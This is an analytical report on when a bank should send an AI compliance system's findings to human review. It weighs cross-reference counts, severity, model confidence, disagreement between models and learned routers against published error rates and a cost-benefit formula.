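The tree has no weights, but someone has to choose the size at which it counts as large. *Law Smells* defines this threshold as the largest number of references that is still acceptable to follow, but doesn't set a number. Missed links also affect a tree more, because losing one near the start cuts off everything behind it. If only one path leads to a provision three steps away, the software reaches it 67% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. Federal law is so interconnected that a tree without a depth limit can grow far past anything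 relevant to the duty. Guo and colleagues ran into a related problem with ComplianceNLP, where 41% of the slowest responses involved documents that required more than five steps through the graph, mostly because of nested Basel III amendments. They are considering a limit, but it could cut off references that matter.

Another approach is to combine references with the wording of the text. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, scored 1,660 Greek laws from 2019 to 2025 with this formula:

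complexity = 3.0 + 0.6 × hedging phrases + 0.04 × references to other laws

Hedging phrases, such as "notwithstanding", "subject to" and "except where", signal that a rule has conditions or exceptions. The score can't go above 10, and its minimum of 1 is never reached because the formula starts at 3. A law with five hedging phrases and 50 references scores 3.0 + 3.0 + 2.0, or 8.0.

Counting hedging phrases captures difficulty that a reference count misses, since an exception can make a rule difficult even if it cites nothing. The weights are harder to defend. One hedging phrase counts as much as 15 references, and three references add only 0.12 points. Antonakaki and Ioannidis chose the weights to spread the laws in their collection across the scale, and they say that nobody has validated them. As a check, they compared the scores with a language model's ranking of 20 laws. The five laws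 that the model ranked as most complex were all in the top quarter by the formula. This supports the formula only mildly, because no legal expert had judged the laws.

The formula also adds up totals for a whole law, so a long law scores higher than a short one written in the same style. To apply it to single obligations, a bank would have to fit new weights to its own records of where the AI went wrong, and the quality of those records would limit how accurate the weights could be.

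### A fixed threshold in a growing network

Cross-references are also becoming more common in legal texts. *Measuring Law Over Time* reports that references among American federal regulations rose 159% between 1998 and 2019, from about 135,000 to 348,000. The number of words rose 92%, so references per thousand words went from 3.1 to 4.1. Most sections still cite little or nothing, but the group with very many references has grown. A fixed threshold of three references will tend to select a larger share of regulations over time.

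Drafting habits also differ between countries. In 2019, German federal statutes had about 19 references per thousand words, compared with about 5 in American ones. Part of that gap arises because German uses one compound word where English uses several, and the search patterns for the two countries also differed. But legislators also organize their laws differently. Katz and colleagues found that between 1994 and 2018 the number of chapters, sections and other structural units grew by 83% in American statutes and the number of references by 53%. In Germany the units grew by 34% and the references by 81%. They suggest that the two are substitutes, since a legislature can fit new material into existing law by adding either units or references. Three references may be ordinary in one body of law and unusual in another, so a bank subject to several bodies of law has reason to set a separate threshold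 for each.

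## Whether complex source text predicts AI errors

Even an exact reference count is a useful trigger only if the findings it selects are wrong more often than the rest. ComplianceNLP's rule is based on a steady fall in grounding accuracy as references increase. A test on Korean research-funding rules shows a much steeper fall, while a test on the EU's AI Act shows almost none.

### How references can lead to errors

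A search may fail to retrieve a provision the model needs. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a question sent to South Korea's fire agency about whether an open-air corridor counts towards floor area in deciding if a floor is "windowless", a status that requires extra equipment such as sprinklers. The decree that defines a windowless floor relies on a separate building-law provision for how to measure floor area. A text search easily finds the decree, but the building-law provision shares little wording with the question. Across 876 real questions to the agency, a text search placed 49% of the needed provisions in its top ten results. Following citations raised this to 53%. With a stronger search model, the gain was smaller, from 54% to 55%.

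Models often give a definite answer even when the text they need is missing. Chae's team had GPT-4o write 3,395 multiple-choice questions that a model could answer only by reading two linked provisions together. With both provisions, five models answered 79% to 86% correctly. The team then withheld the second provision and added the option "cannot be determined", which became the right answer. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, and the four open models chose it between 43% and 54% of the time. ComplianceNLP's model doesn't have this option, since it must label each policy compliant, a partial gap or a full gap.

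Supplying the missing text helps. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) tested six small models on Bangladeshi law, and five of them gained 15 to 19 percentage points when they received the governing section along with four others from the same act.

References also bring more provisions on the same subject into the model's input, which gives the model more chances to attach a statement to the wrong provision. Guo and colleagues name this as the main grounding failure in complex obligations. For example, the system may mistake a measure in a detailed EU regulation for the directive article it implements. Stronger models make similar mistakes. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search cited 99% of the expected articles and annexes of the AI Act, but only 90% when the citation also had to give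 the right subdivision.

Even with the right texts, a model can apply their conditions wrongly. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety rule that applies only above 50 megapascals. If the model drops that condition, the rule seems to apply at any pressure. Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, got 26% of such conditions wrong.

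AI models can also misapply rules that contain few cross-references. American evidence law defines hearsay, roughly, as a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. That definition fits in one sentence, so it would rank as easy by cross-reference count. Yet in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 35 of 47 hearsay cases correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 got 39 and GPT-5.4 got 40, while a rule engine got 45.

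### The decline in ComplianceNLP's grounding accuracy

The published figures fall by a similar proportion at each step:

| References in the source obligation | Grounding accuracy | Not grounded | Relative loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 2.9% | |
| One | 93.4% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Two | 89.8% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Three or more | 84.6% | 15.4% | 5.8% |

Each additional reference lowers accuracy by about 4% of its previous value, as would an extra step that fails about one time in 25. The last drop is larger, but the last group also includes obligations with more than three references. If the 4% pattern continued, accuracy would be about 86% with exactly three references and 83% with four, and a mixture of the two could easily average 84.6%. So the figures show no jump at three. An obligation with two references is already more than three times as likely to produce an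 ungrounded output as one with none. A bank may still choose three as its threshold to limit the number of reviews.

The precision of these figures is also unclear, because Guo and colleagues don't give the size of the top group. They report the breakdown alongside a hand check of 200 outputs. If 26 of those were in the top group, for example, 84.6% would mean 22 grounded outputs, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) would run from about 66% to 94%, which includes the figures for one and two references. If they instead ran the automatic check on the whole extraction test set, the group would contain about 200 obligations and the interval would narrow to 79% to 89%.

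Accuracy was lower still, at about 79%, on nested conditional obligations that span several articles. This estimate is based on 38 cases, so its interval runs from about 64% to 89%. Nested conditions may well lower accuracy further, but the sample is too small to establish that these obligations are harder than others with three or more references.

The breakdown also doesn't fit the system's reported average of 94.2%. The figures for one, two and three or more references average 91.5% when weighted by the shares of sentences in the extraction test set (62%, 27% and 11%). Even if every sentence in the first group had no references, the average would be 93.8%. Either the breakdown comes from a different mix of obligations or one of the figures is wrong.

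It is also unclear what the 84.6% measures. In their main results, Guo and colleagues present it as the share of outputs that the source supports. In their discussion of limitations, they compare it with 95.4% for simple obligations, which is the rate at which the automatic checker agreed with human judges. If 84.6% is also an agreement rate, the checker becomes less reliable as references increase. That would be a good reason for human review, but it wouldn't show that the findings themselves contain more errors.

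### Length, source and wrong verdicts

Heavily referenced obligations differ from others in ways that could themselves lower accuracy. For example, they usually take more sentences to explain, and each sentence is another chance to be wrong. ComplianceNLP's grounding accuracy was 96.1% for outputs under 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), 93.8% for 50 to 150 tokens and 89.4% for longer ones. If each sentence independently had a 97% chance of being grounded, a one-sentence output would be fully grounded 97% of the time and a five-sentence output 86% of the time, regardless of how complex the law was.

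Length probably explains only part of the decline. Accuracy falls by 6.7 points from the shortest to the longest outputs, but by 12.5 points from no references to three or more. If only length mattered, accuracy in the top reference group would be near 89% even if every output in it were over 150 tokens, but it is 85%. This estimate is rough, because outputs about the most complex obligations could be far longer than 150 tokens. Guo and colleagues don't report accuracy by reference count within each length band, which would help separate the two effects.

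The source of the rule matters less than the number of cross-references. Grounding accuracy was 95.8% for SEC rules, 94.1% for MiFID II and 92.4% for Basel III. Even if every obligation with three or more references came from Basel III, that framework's lower average accuracy would explain less than half of the decline.

The length of the input may matter too, because each followed reference adds text for the model to read. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on sets of regulatory documents and counted errors in details such as limits, units and conditions. The error rate rose from 22% with one to three documents to 36% with eight to fifteen. Sets with more documents were also longer, so this test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of documents either.

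All of these figures concern explanations, citations or details rather than verdicts. In the AI Act test, Virgolin and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.18) between giving a correct answer and citing the correct provisions. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), the open model Gemma gave 371 correct answers to civil-law questions without citing the right provision. Those answers contained 548 wrong but properly formatted citations, 42% of which were within 50 articles of the right one.

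The best evidence on verdicts in ComplianceNLP comes from 17 full gaps that the system missed in testing. Guo and colleagues attribute 29% of these misses, or about five, to obligations that depended on three or more references. Only 11% of sentences in the separate extraction test had that many, so such obligations seem to be overrepresented among the errors. But five cases are few, and more of the misses (35%) involved duties that the text implies without stating. Failures to resolve references also accounted for only 1.0 of the 4.3 points of F1 that the system lost when extraction errors affected later steps, while 2.9 points came from marking the wrong start or end of a term.

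### A steeper fall on Korean funding rules

Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, built a test called RegOps-Bench from 12 South Korean documents, ranging from statutes to a practical manual and mostly about public research funding. The test has 231 questions, such as whether a project with a foreign partner needs approval to change its budget. Each question gets the highest difficulty level whose criteria it meets. The criteria are based on the provisions and conditions needed to answer the question.

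| Level | Main triggers | Mean provisions needed | Cross-document | Conditional | All provisions found by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One reference and no condition | 1.3 | 0% | 0% | 89.6% |
| 2 | Two or more references, or a condition | 2.2 | 0% | 88% | 59.3% |
| 3 | Four or more references, or a link to another document | 5.7 | 56% | 11% | 20.0% |
| 4 | A condition combined with, for example, a link to another document or a sanction | 6.1 | 67% | 100% | 10.5% |

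The best method, RefWalk, follows citations between documents and returns ten candidate provisions. An ordinary search by meaning did worse at every level, falling from 85.4% to 5.3%.

Part of this fall occurs because finding six provisions is harder than finding one. At level 1, the method found 90.6% of the individual provisions. If it found each of six provisions independently at that rate, it would retrieve the complete set 55% of the time. At level 4, it retrieved the complete set only 10.5% of the time. The individual provisions were also harder to find at that level, and the method found only 43.4% of them.

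Comparing levels 3 and 4 gives some idea of what conditions add. Questions at the two levels need similar numbers of provisions and are about equally likely to span documents, but conditions are rare at level 3 and universal at level 4. The share of individual provisions found was almost the same (44.0% at level 3 and 43.4% at level 4). The rate of complete retrieval fell by about half, from 9 of 45 questions to 6 of 57, but that difference could be chance. Conditions therefore seem to make retrieval only a little harder, though they can still affect what the model does with the text it receives.

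The effects of reference count and cross-document links are harder to separate. The share of individual provisions found drops most between levels 2 and 3, from 73.3% to 44.0%. Between the same levels, the mean number of provisions rises from 2.2 to 5.7, and the share of questions that need more than one document rises from zero to over half. Ju and Lee don't report results for questions that need many provisions from one document, or two provisions from two documents. If links between documents cause most of the errors, a trigger based on citations of other documents could work better for a bank than one that counts every reference.

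Ju and Lee also tested their method on 100 questions about HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. They call these rules flat because answering the questions doesn't require moving through layers of documents. The eight search methods they compared found between 90% and 100% of the needed rules, with 99% for RefWalk. But for these questions they instructed the model to cite one rule by default, so the questions resemble level 1, where RefWalk found 90.6%. The HIPAA result confirms that looking up a single provision is easy, but it doesn't show whether the difficulty elsewhere comes more from layered documents or from the number of provisions.

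The decline also depends on where the questions came from. Staff at a Korean research-funding institute received and answered 56 of them, and a language model generated the other 175 from those. The table gives RefWalk's citation score, its F1 for citing the needed provisions.

| Level | Generated questions: mean provisions | Generated questions: citation score | Real questions: mean provisions | Real questions: citation score |
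|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 87.3 | 1.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 71.6 | 1.7 | 56.3 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 29.0 | 2.9 | 51.9 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 30.3 | 3.6 | 53.2 |

The score doesn't fall on the real questions. Levels 1, 3 and 4 have only 9 to 11 real questions each, so noise could hide a moderate decline. But the averages for these questions run from 1.4 to 3.6 provisions, which covers the range around a threshold of three. The steep decline appears among generated questions that need more than six provisions.

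The answer key may make that decline look larger than it is. Four practitioners checked a sample of 60 questions. At least two of them agreed that the key listed an unnecessary provision for 12 of the 47 generated questions, and for none of the 13 real ones. If most of these unnecessary provisions are in the long lists at levels 3 and 4, the system lost points at those levels for leaving them out.

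RegOps-Bench counts the provisions needed to answer a question, while a bank would count the citations in a single provision. The test is therefore good evidence that assembling several provisions is difficult, but only indirect evidence for a rule based on direct references.

### Difficulty ratings in the EU AI Act test

The 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge, organized by the consultancy regenold, gives less support to the idea that complexity predicts errors. Virgolin and colleagues wrote 110 open questions about the act. Each came with up to five criteria for a correct answer, usually a list of expected references, and the question writer's estimate of its difficulty. Eight systems answered them: five built for regulatory work and three general baselines, two of which used GPT-5.5. Each answered once directly and once after a long conversation in which a simulated user disputed its first answer.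 GPT-5.4 graded the answers against the criteria, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 grades in a sample.

| Rated difficulty | Questions | Mean criteria | Answers that failed at least one criterion | Mean expected references | Expected references missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34 | 1.8 | 16.6% | 1.1 | 23.3% |
| Medium | 58 | 2.8 | 15.8% | 1.3 | 22.4% |
| Hard | 18 | 3.7 | 30.8% | 1.8 | 24.0% |

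(The last two columns leave out 12 questions for which the team expected no references.)

The correlation between rated difficulty and missed references was almost exactly zero. Difficulty weakly predicted wrong answers (its correlation with fully correct answers was −0.24), but that link was no longer statistically significant after the team controlled for the number of criteria. Hard questions seem to have produced more failures mainly because they had more parts to get right.

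Whether this counts against a complexity trigger depends on why the hard questions had more parts. The question writer chose the grading criteria, and someone else might have divided the same answers into fewer parts. If that explains the difference, the extra failures come from the grading. But complex law may also require answers with more parts, in which case controlling for the number of parts hides one way that complexity leads to errors. A review rule can work even if each part of a finding is no harder, as long as findings with more parts contain an error more often.

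The systems also missed about 23% of expected references at every level of difficulty. At that rate, an answer that needs one reference would be complete 77% of the time, and one that needs three would be complete 46% of the time if each miss were independent. ComplianceNLP's figures also show a roughly steady failure rate per reference, though a much lower one.

Rated difficulty is also not the same as reference count. Even the hard questions had fewer than two expected references on average, so the challenge provides little evidence about text with three or more. The worst results show that answers can be unreliable even when few references are expected. Of the ten questions on which systems most often missed a reference, three had one expected reference, six had two and one had six. On a question about AI systems that interact directly with people, every system missed at least one of the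 two expected references in both rounds. The assistant that scored highest on the act, from Pharos Labs, cited Article 50(1) but not Article 50(4).

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that accuracy did not fall steadily as questions became more complex. Nearly all models did best on questions of medium complexity and worst on those of high complexity. Questions about legal exceptions were among those the models answered best. The simple questions required exact facts, such as which court had decided a case or whether a certain rule existed, and models often gave an approximate answer. A compliance system given the source text should make fewer such mistakes, but it can still get a date or limit wrong when the source is simple.

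### Whether stronger models remove the pattern

Guo and colleagues measured ComplianceNLP's decline with a small model based on a 2024 release and did not repeat the breakdown with a stronger one. Other tests suggest that better models make fewer errors overall but still make errors more often on complex cases. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B specifically to avoid wrong details, its error rate fell from 22% to 8% on the shortest inputs and from 36% to 15% on the longest. The longest inputs produced 1.6 times as many errors per detail as the shortest before training and 1.9 times as many afterwards.

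RegOps-Bench shows something similar for model size. With RefWalk, citation scores fell by more than half between level 1, the easiest, and level 4, the hardest, for both a 4-billion-parameter model (68.4 to 29.2) and a 35-billion-parameter model (79.0 to 34.7). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's leading model early in 2026, scored 54.6 over all questions, about the same as the 35-billion-parameter model's 54.9. All three models depended on the same search step, and even a more capable model can't cite a provision that the search didn't return.

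Better search would solve only part of the problem. When Ju and Lee gave the 35-billion-parameter model exactly the right provisions and nothing else, its citation score with ordinary prompting rose from 46.7 to 82.9. That score overstates the model's skill at citing, because it had no wrong provisions to cite. The model still had to work out what the provisions meant together, and the score for the content of its answers rose only from 37.7 to 44.0.

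Newer systems can run several rounds of searches themselves, so they should miss fewer linked provisions than software that fetches five passages once, but they still miss many. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test on Thai law, Gemini 4 Carbon and other commercial models with a search tool had F1 scores of 46 to 66 for citing the sections the court had relied on. These are overall scores, so they don't show how performance changes with the number of sections.

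Models also still have difficulty recognizing that something is missing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, gave models accounts of Chinese civil cases, half of which lacked facts essential to the outcome. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling complete from incomplete accounts, with an F1 score of 72. Missing facts are different from missing provisions, but a compliance system faces the same choice between stopping to look for more and answering with what it has.

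For a trigger, the relative difference in error rates matters more than their overall level. If a better model cut every error rate in the ComplianceNLP table by four-fifths, outputs about obligations with three or more references would still be about five times as likely to be ungrounded as those about obligations with none. But an analyst reviewing the first group would have to read about 32 outputs, instead of six or seven, to find an ungrounded one. A bank that changes its model should therefore measure the error rates again, by number of references and by length, and count wrong verdicts separately from weak explanations.

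## Choosing what triggers a review

ComplianceNLP's outputs are wrong more often as references increase. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on this error rate, but also on how much harm an uncaught error would do, how often reviewers catch errors and how long they take. Together, these factors give little support for reviewing only findings that are both severe and heavily referenced.

### When a review is worth its cost

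Let p be the chance that a finding is wrong, L the loss if the error escapes, d the detection rate (the share of errors that reviewers catch) and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the bank expects to lose p × L. With one, it pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L from errors the reviewer misses. The review is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

*Act or Escalate?* (2026), a paper on when language models should hand a decision to a person, links such rules to cost-sensitive classification, which sets decision thresholds according to how bad each kind of mistake is.

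A reference count can stand in for p, and severity for L. For c, we use 47 minutes, the average time that analysts in the user study by Guo and colleagues needed to process an update by hand. Guo and colleagues don't report a detection rate, so we assume that d is 0.6.

| References in the source obligation | Chance of error | A review pays if an escaped error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 45 analyst-hours |
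| One | 6.6% | 20 analyst-hours |
| Two | 10.2% | 13 analyst-hours |
| Three or more | 15.4% | 8.5 analyst-hours |

In the first row, 47 minutes ÷ (0.029 × 0.6) is about 2,700 minutes, or 45 hours. Each figure in the last column is also the analyst time the bank spends per error caught. The error rates are for ungrounded outputs, and the rates for wrong verdicts may differ. In the trial, analysts rejected 9.3% of flagged gaps as false alarms, so the break-even loss for an average flagged gap is 14 hours.

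A faster review is worth its cost even when errors cause smaller losses, unless it also catches proportionally fewer errors. A 15-minute check with the system's help would have the same break-even points as the 47-minute check if it caught 19% of errors instead of 60%. The bank would still gain more from the 47-minute check when errors are very costly.

The inequality leaves out the harm done when reviewers overturn correct findings. Suppose they overturn 1% of correct findings (an invented figure). They would then fix about 17 errors and create about 10 among 1,000 findings with no references, compared with about 92 fixed and 8 created among 1,000 findings with three or more. When errors are rare, the mistakes that careless reviewers introduce can cancel much of the benefit of review.

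### Severity "and" references, or severity alone

The published rule covers High and Critical findings with three or more references. It is the cheapest policy only if an escaped error costs between 8.5 and 13 analyst-hours in a High or Critical finding and less than 8.5 in a Moderate one. If an error in a High or Critical finding costs more than 13 analyst-hours, findings with two references deserve review as well. An uncorrected error in a Critical finding seems very unlikely to cost a bank less than two days of one analyst's time.

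More plausible losses lead to a different rule. Suppose an escaped error causes a loss of 4 hours if the finding is Minor, 15 if it is Moderate, 50 if it is Major and 400 if it is Critical. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the losses interact with the reference count. Each entry is p × d × L, the expected loss in minutes that a review would prevent, and a review is worthwhile if the entry is above 47.

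| Severity | No references | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Moderate | 16 | 36 | 55 | 83 |
| Major | 52 | 119 | 184 | 277 |
| Critical | 418 | 950 | 1,469 | 2,218 |

With these losses, the bank should review every Major and Critical finding, along with Moderate findings that have at least two references. Joining the severity and reference-count conditions with "and" would skip a Critical finding without references, although a 47-minute review would prevent an expected loss of seven hours. Joining them with "or" would cover all the severe findings, but it would also send analysts Minor findings with three references, for little return. Using severity alone is much better than "and" and nearly as good as the ideal rule, because it misses only those Moderate findings, where a review saves little more time than it takes.

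Assuming different losses would move the boundaries. But the error rate is only about five times as high with three or more references as with none, and a Critical error probably does more than five times the harm of a Moderate one. The reference count is most useful in the middle of the severity scale, where it can settle a close decision.

Severity is an imperfect stand-in for L, however, because the grade is only meaningful if the gap is real. If the gap is a false alarm, the bank loses only the time spent on a needless policy change. The larger losses come when the system understates a real gap or recommends the wrong fix. The system also assigns the severity grade itself, so if it grades a Critical gap as Moderate, that dangerous error also keeps the finding from triggering a review.

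When analysts have a fixed number of hours, the bank needs to rank findings instead of applying a cut-off, and it can rank them by p × d × L ÷ c. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar score on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them with planted errors. Their score multiplies the risk of error by how easily someone could fix it and by its impact, then divides by the cost of review. With time for 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, while ranking by the full score selected about 102. Both rankings selected almost the same number of errors overall.

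The gain had a drawback. In one run that Park and colleagues break down by error type, the full score left every answer that overstated the scope of a claim unreviewed, because the evidence rarely pointed to one correct wording. Misreading a condition in a heavily referenced rule is a similar error. A compliance analyst doesn't need to repair such a finding on the spot, since rejecting it stops it from taking effect. A bank that adopts this score should therefore factor in the chance that a reviewer will notice the error rather than the ease of fixing it.

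### How many errors a threshold reaches

Among 1,000 obligations with the same mix as ComplianceNLP's extraction test set, 620 would have one reference, 270 would have two and 110 would have three or more. At the error rates above, there would be about 41 errors in the first group, 28 in the second and 17 in the third (85.4 in all before rounding). A threshold of three references would send 11% of the obligations to review, and these would include about 20% of the errors. A threshold of two would send 38%, with about 52% of the errors. A random sample would include about the same share of the errors as of the obligations.

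This calculation is illustrative because the mix and the error rates come from different samples. If the obligations in the first group had no references, which is possible given the published mix, a threshold of three references would send 27% of the errors to review, and a threshold of two would send 71%.

If reviewers detect 60% of the errors in the findings they review, they would catch about 12% of all errors under a threshold of three and 31% under a threshold of two, so most errors would go uncaught either way. Undercounted references lower the 12% figure further. A bank that lowers the threshold from three to two would add 270 reviews per 1,000 obligations and catch about 16 more errors, with roughly 13 hours of review for each additional error caught.

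### Confidence and disagreement

A trigger can also use measures of the model's confidence, such as the probabilities it assigns to its own words or its answer when asked whether its first answer was right. *Confidently Wrong*, a 2026 paper by Wang (not the hearsay study mentioned earlier, which has the same short title), tested such measures on about 6,100 financial questions on company filings. It used three small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which got 30% to 40% of the questions wrong. Reviewing the 20% of answers that a model rated least likely to be right would catch 32% to 37% of its errors.

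This trigger is weak at catching errors that the model makes confidently. Wang had each model answer the same question eight more times and looked at wrong answers that never changed. When the models' ratings of their own answers determined which 20% of answers to review, that 20% included 22% to 23% of these errors for two models and only 7% for the third. A random sample of the same size would have included about 20%.

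Wang also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. The probe flagged 38% to 45% of all errors at the same budget, and 26% to 40% of the confident ones. It works only if the bank runs the model itself and can see its internal activity. It lost much of its accuracy when Wang moved it from one set of financial questions to another, so a bank would have to train a new probe for each task.

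Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, also studied content moderation, where models judge whether posts break a platform's rules. Asking a model to reason step by step inflated its confidence and made the scores less reliable. They let models give one of two reasons for being unsure: missing evidence or an unclear rule. That distinction would suit compliance work, because an analyst can look up a missing document, but an unclear rule may need a decision from the legal department.

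Disagreement between answers is another sign that a finding may be wrong. The bank can run one model several times, or use two models, and review the findings on which the answers differ. This misses errors on which the answers agree. In Wang's test, 15% to 23% of the answers that stayed the same in all eight repeats were incorrect.

Two models can share errors as well. In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite check product photos for the retailer Wayfair against 11 rules. One version answered directly and the other could reason first. When judging whether the product was the photo's main focus, the direct version was wrong 31.9% of the time and the reasoning version 20.6%. Both were wrong on 17.4% of photos, compared with the 6.6% expected if their errors were independent. Since the answer is pass or fail,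 the two versions agreed whenever both were wrong.

By these figures, a disagreement trigger would select 17.7% of the photos. Those photos would include 45% of the direct version's errors but only 16% of the reasoning version's, slightly fewer than a random sample of the same size would include. A weaker second model therefore adds little to the search for a stronger model's errors. Models from different developers may share fewer errors, but if both use the same retrieved passages, a missing provision can lead them to the same error.

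### Document families, novelty alarms and random samples

Some triggers depend on the kind of document rather than on the individual finding, such as a policy of reviewing every Basel III document. Basel III supplied 28% of the sentences in the extraction test set and had the lowest grounding accuracy of the three frameworks, so reviewing all of it would reach about 37% of ungrounded outputs. Selecting the same number of obligations by reference count would reach only slightly more, about 40%. The document-based trigger is simpler, but reviewers would spend time on the easy parts of Basel III and miss the difficult parts of MiFID II.

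Narrower categories can work better as triggers. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decide whether each change in a cancer patient's drugs started a new line of treatment. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the errors. Oni's team identified this category after seeing where the errors were, so errors in the next batch would probably be less concentrated there. A bank could look for similar clusters of errors in its own records, perhaps in amendments that revise earlier amendments.

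Past records don't cover kinds of document that are new to the system, but novelty alarms catch some of them. ComplianceNLP's dashboard keeps a running average of the model's confidence and raises an alarm when confidence on new documents falls more than two standard deviations below it. (A standard deviation measures how widely values usually vary.) The Basel III amendment described earlier, with an average confidence of 0.62 against the usual 0.84, would trigger the alarm only if the standard deviation was below 0.11. The team also watched for documents whose wording differed from recent ones and for unusual feedback from analysts. Together, these signals identified three shifts in four months.

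Some alarms will be due to chance. If the dashboard tested one average a day and the averages followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary days would fall below the line, or roughly three days in four months. Guo and colleagues don't report how many false alarms they had. The method can also miss real changes. A slow decline pulls the running average down with it, and a new type of rule that the model misreads with full confidence causes no drop. When an alarm sounds, the bank has to hold or recheck the affected findings, including those issued in the hours before the alarm.

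Random selection is the least efficient way to find errors, but it is necessary because the other triggers leave some groups of findings almost entirely unread. Without a random sample from those groups, the bank can't estimate p for them and has no evidence that they are safe to skip. Random audits of items the AI didn't flag are for finding omissions.

### Routers that learn from corrections

A bank can also let software learn which findings to send to people. Oni and colleagues propose a method that groups similar decisions and records how often clinicians overturned the model in each group. When a group has few past cases, the method relies mostly on a starting estimate that counts as four cases. If the starting estimate is a 30% chance of error and clinicians have overturned one of six decisions, the new estimate is (1 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ (6 + 4), or 22%. Clinicians then review the patients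 whose decisions have the least support, and their corrections update the estimates.

The team tested this on 136 patients with blood cancer whose cases clinicians had already decided. It measured what share of patients clinicians had to review to leave unreviewed errors in only 5% of the group. They had to review 45% with the new method, 62% when selecting patients by the model's confidence, and 82% when selecting at random. Perfect selection would have required reviewing 30%.

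The bank could group compliance findings by type of document, number of references and type of duty. The reference count would then be one input among several, and the bank's own corrections would determine its weight. But those corrections have to be reliable. If reviewers approve a group of findings without properly checking them, the router receives few corrections and treats the group as safe. It then sends fewer of those findings to review, and nobody discovers the mistake.

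The router that Lyu and colleagues built for Wayfair also had to stay within a fixed limit on reviews. It predicts whether each version of the model will succeed on a photo and sends the photo to a person if both seem likely to fail. It reached 82.8% accuracy with 21.7% of photos reviewed, while a simpler rule based on the models' stated confidence reached 82.0% with 20.0% reviewed. The extra reviews could explain that difference. The router's clearer benefit was using the costly reasoning version less often.

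Both accuracy figures assume that human reviewers are always right. If people had corrected only 60% of the direct version's errors on the photos they received, the router's accuracy would have been about 78%. The router learned from 6,550 labelled photos, while ComplianceNLP's four-month trial produced 116 false alarms. That is enough to adjust a simple rule but not much for training a router with many inputs.

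Deciding when to review requires a sensible cost formula as well as a good prediction of error. Bachar and colleagues combine several signs of doubt into one score and choose the cut-off that minimizes cost. Their formula adds a cost for each error that escapes and subtracts one for each error that review catches, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a moderation error. At that ratio, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 64%, assuming reviewers catch every error, but their formula favours it from 32%. In compliance the ratio is usually far lower. If an escaped error leads to 45 analyst-hours of work, a 47-minute review takes under 2% of that time, and even a small chance of error can justify it.

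### When human review lowers accuracy

These routers assume that people do better than the AI on the cases they receive. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested when that is true. Online participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, with the help of a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper then compared their accuracy at each probability with what the AI would have achieved alone.

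When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved on the AI's. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI was certain were true than on those it rated at 50%. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help and 73.3% when the AI decided alone.

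Agarwal and colleagues then used the same data on how people respond to estimate what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone.

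A bank shouldn't conclude that it can automate every confident finding. The experiment counted all mistakes equally, but a confident error about a Critical gap may cost the bank far more than a review. The participants were amateurs, and compliance analysts should be better at checking a legal source. The policy also needs confidence scores that match actual error rates, which the team obtained from a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers. The result does show that d, the detection rate, varies. People may put less effort into checking the AI when it looks more confident, so a bank should measure d separately for confident and doubtful findings.

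### The case for and against a reference count

The table compares the main triggers. The figures for references and Basel III come from the calculations above, and the router's figures come from its results on the Wayfair photos.

| Trigger | Type of work | Share reviewed | Share of errors reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more references | Compliance | 11% | About 20% |
| Two or more references | Compliance | 38% | About 52% |
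| All Basel III documents | Compliance | 28% | About 37% |
| Model's rating of its own answer | Financial questions | 10% | 18–22% |
| Probe of internal activity | Financial questions | 10% | 22–27% |
| Learned router | Product photos | 22% | 41–47% |

A threshold of three references seems to do about as well as a model's rating of its own answers, but the comparison makes the count look better than it is, because the count falls much further short of a perfect selection. Wang's models made so many errors that even a perfect selection of 10% of their answers would have included only 25% to 33% of the errors. Errors are rarer in the ComplianceNLP calculation, where a perfect selection of 11% of obligations would include every error.

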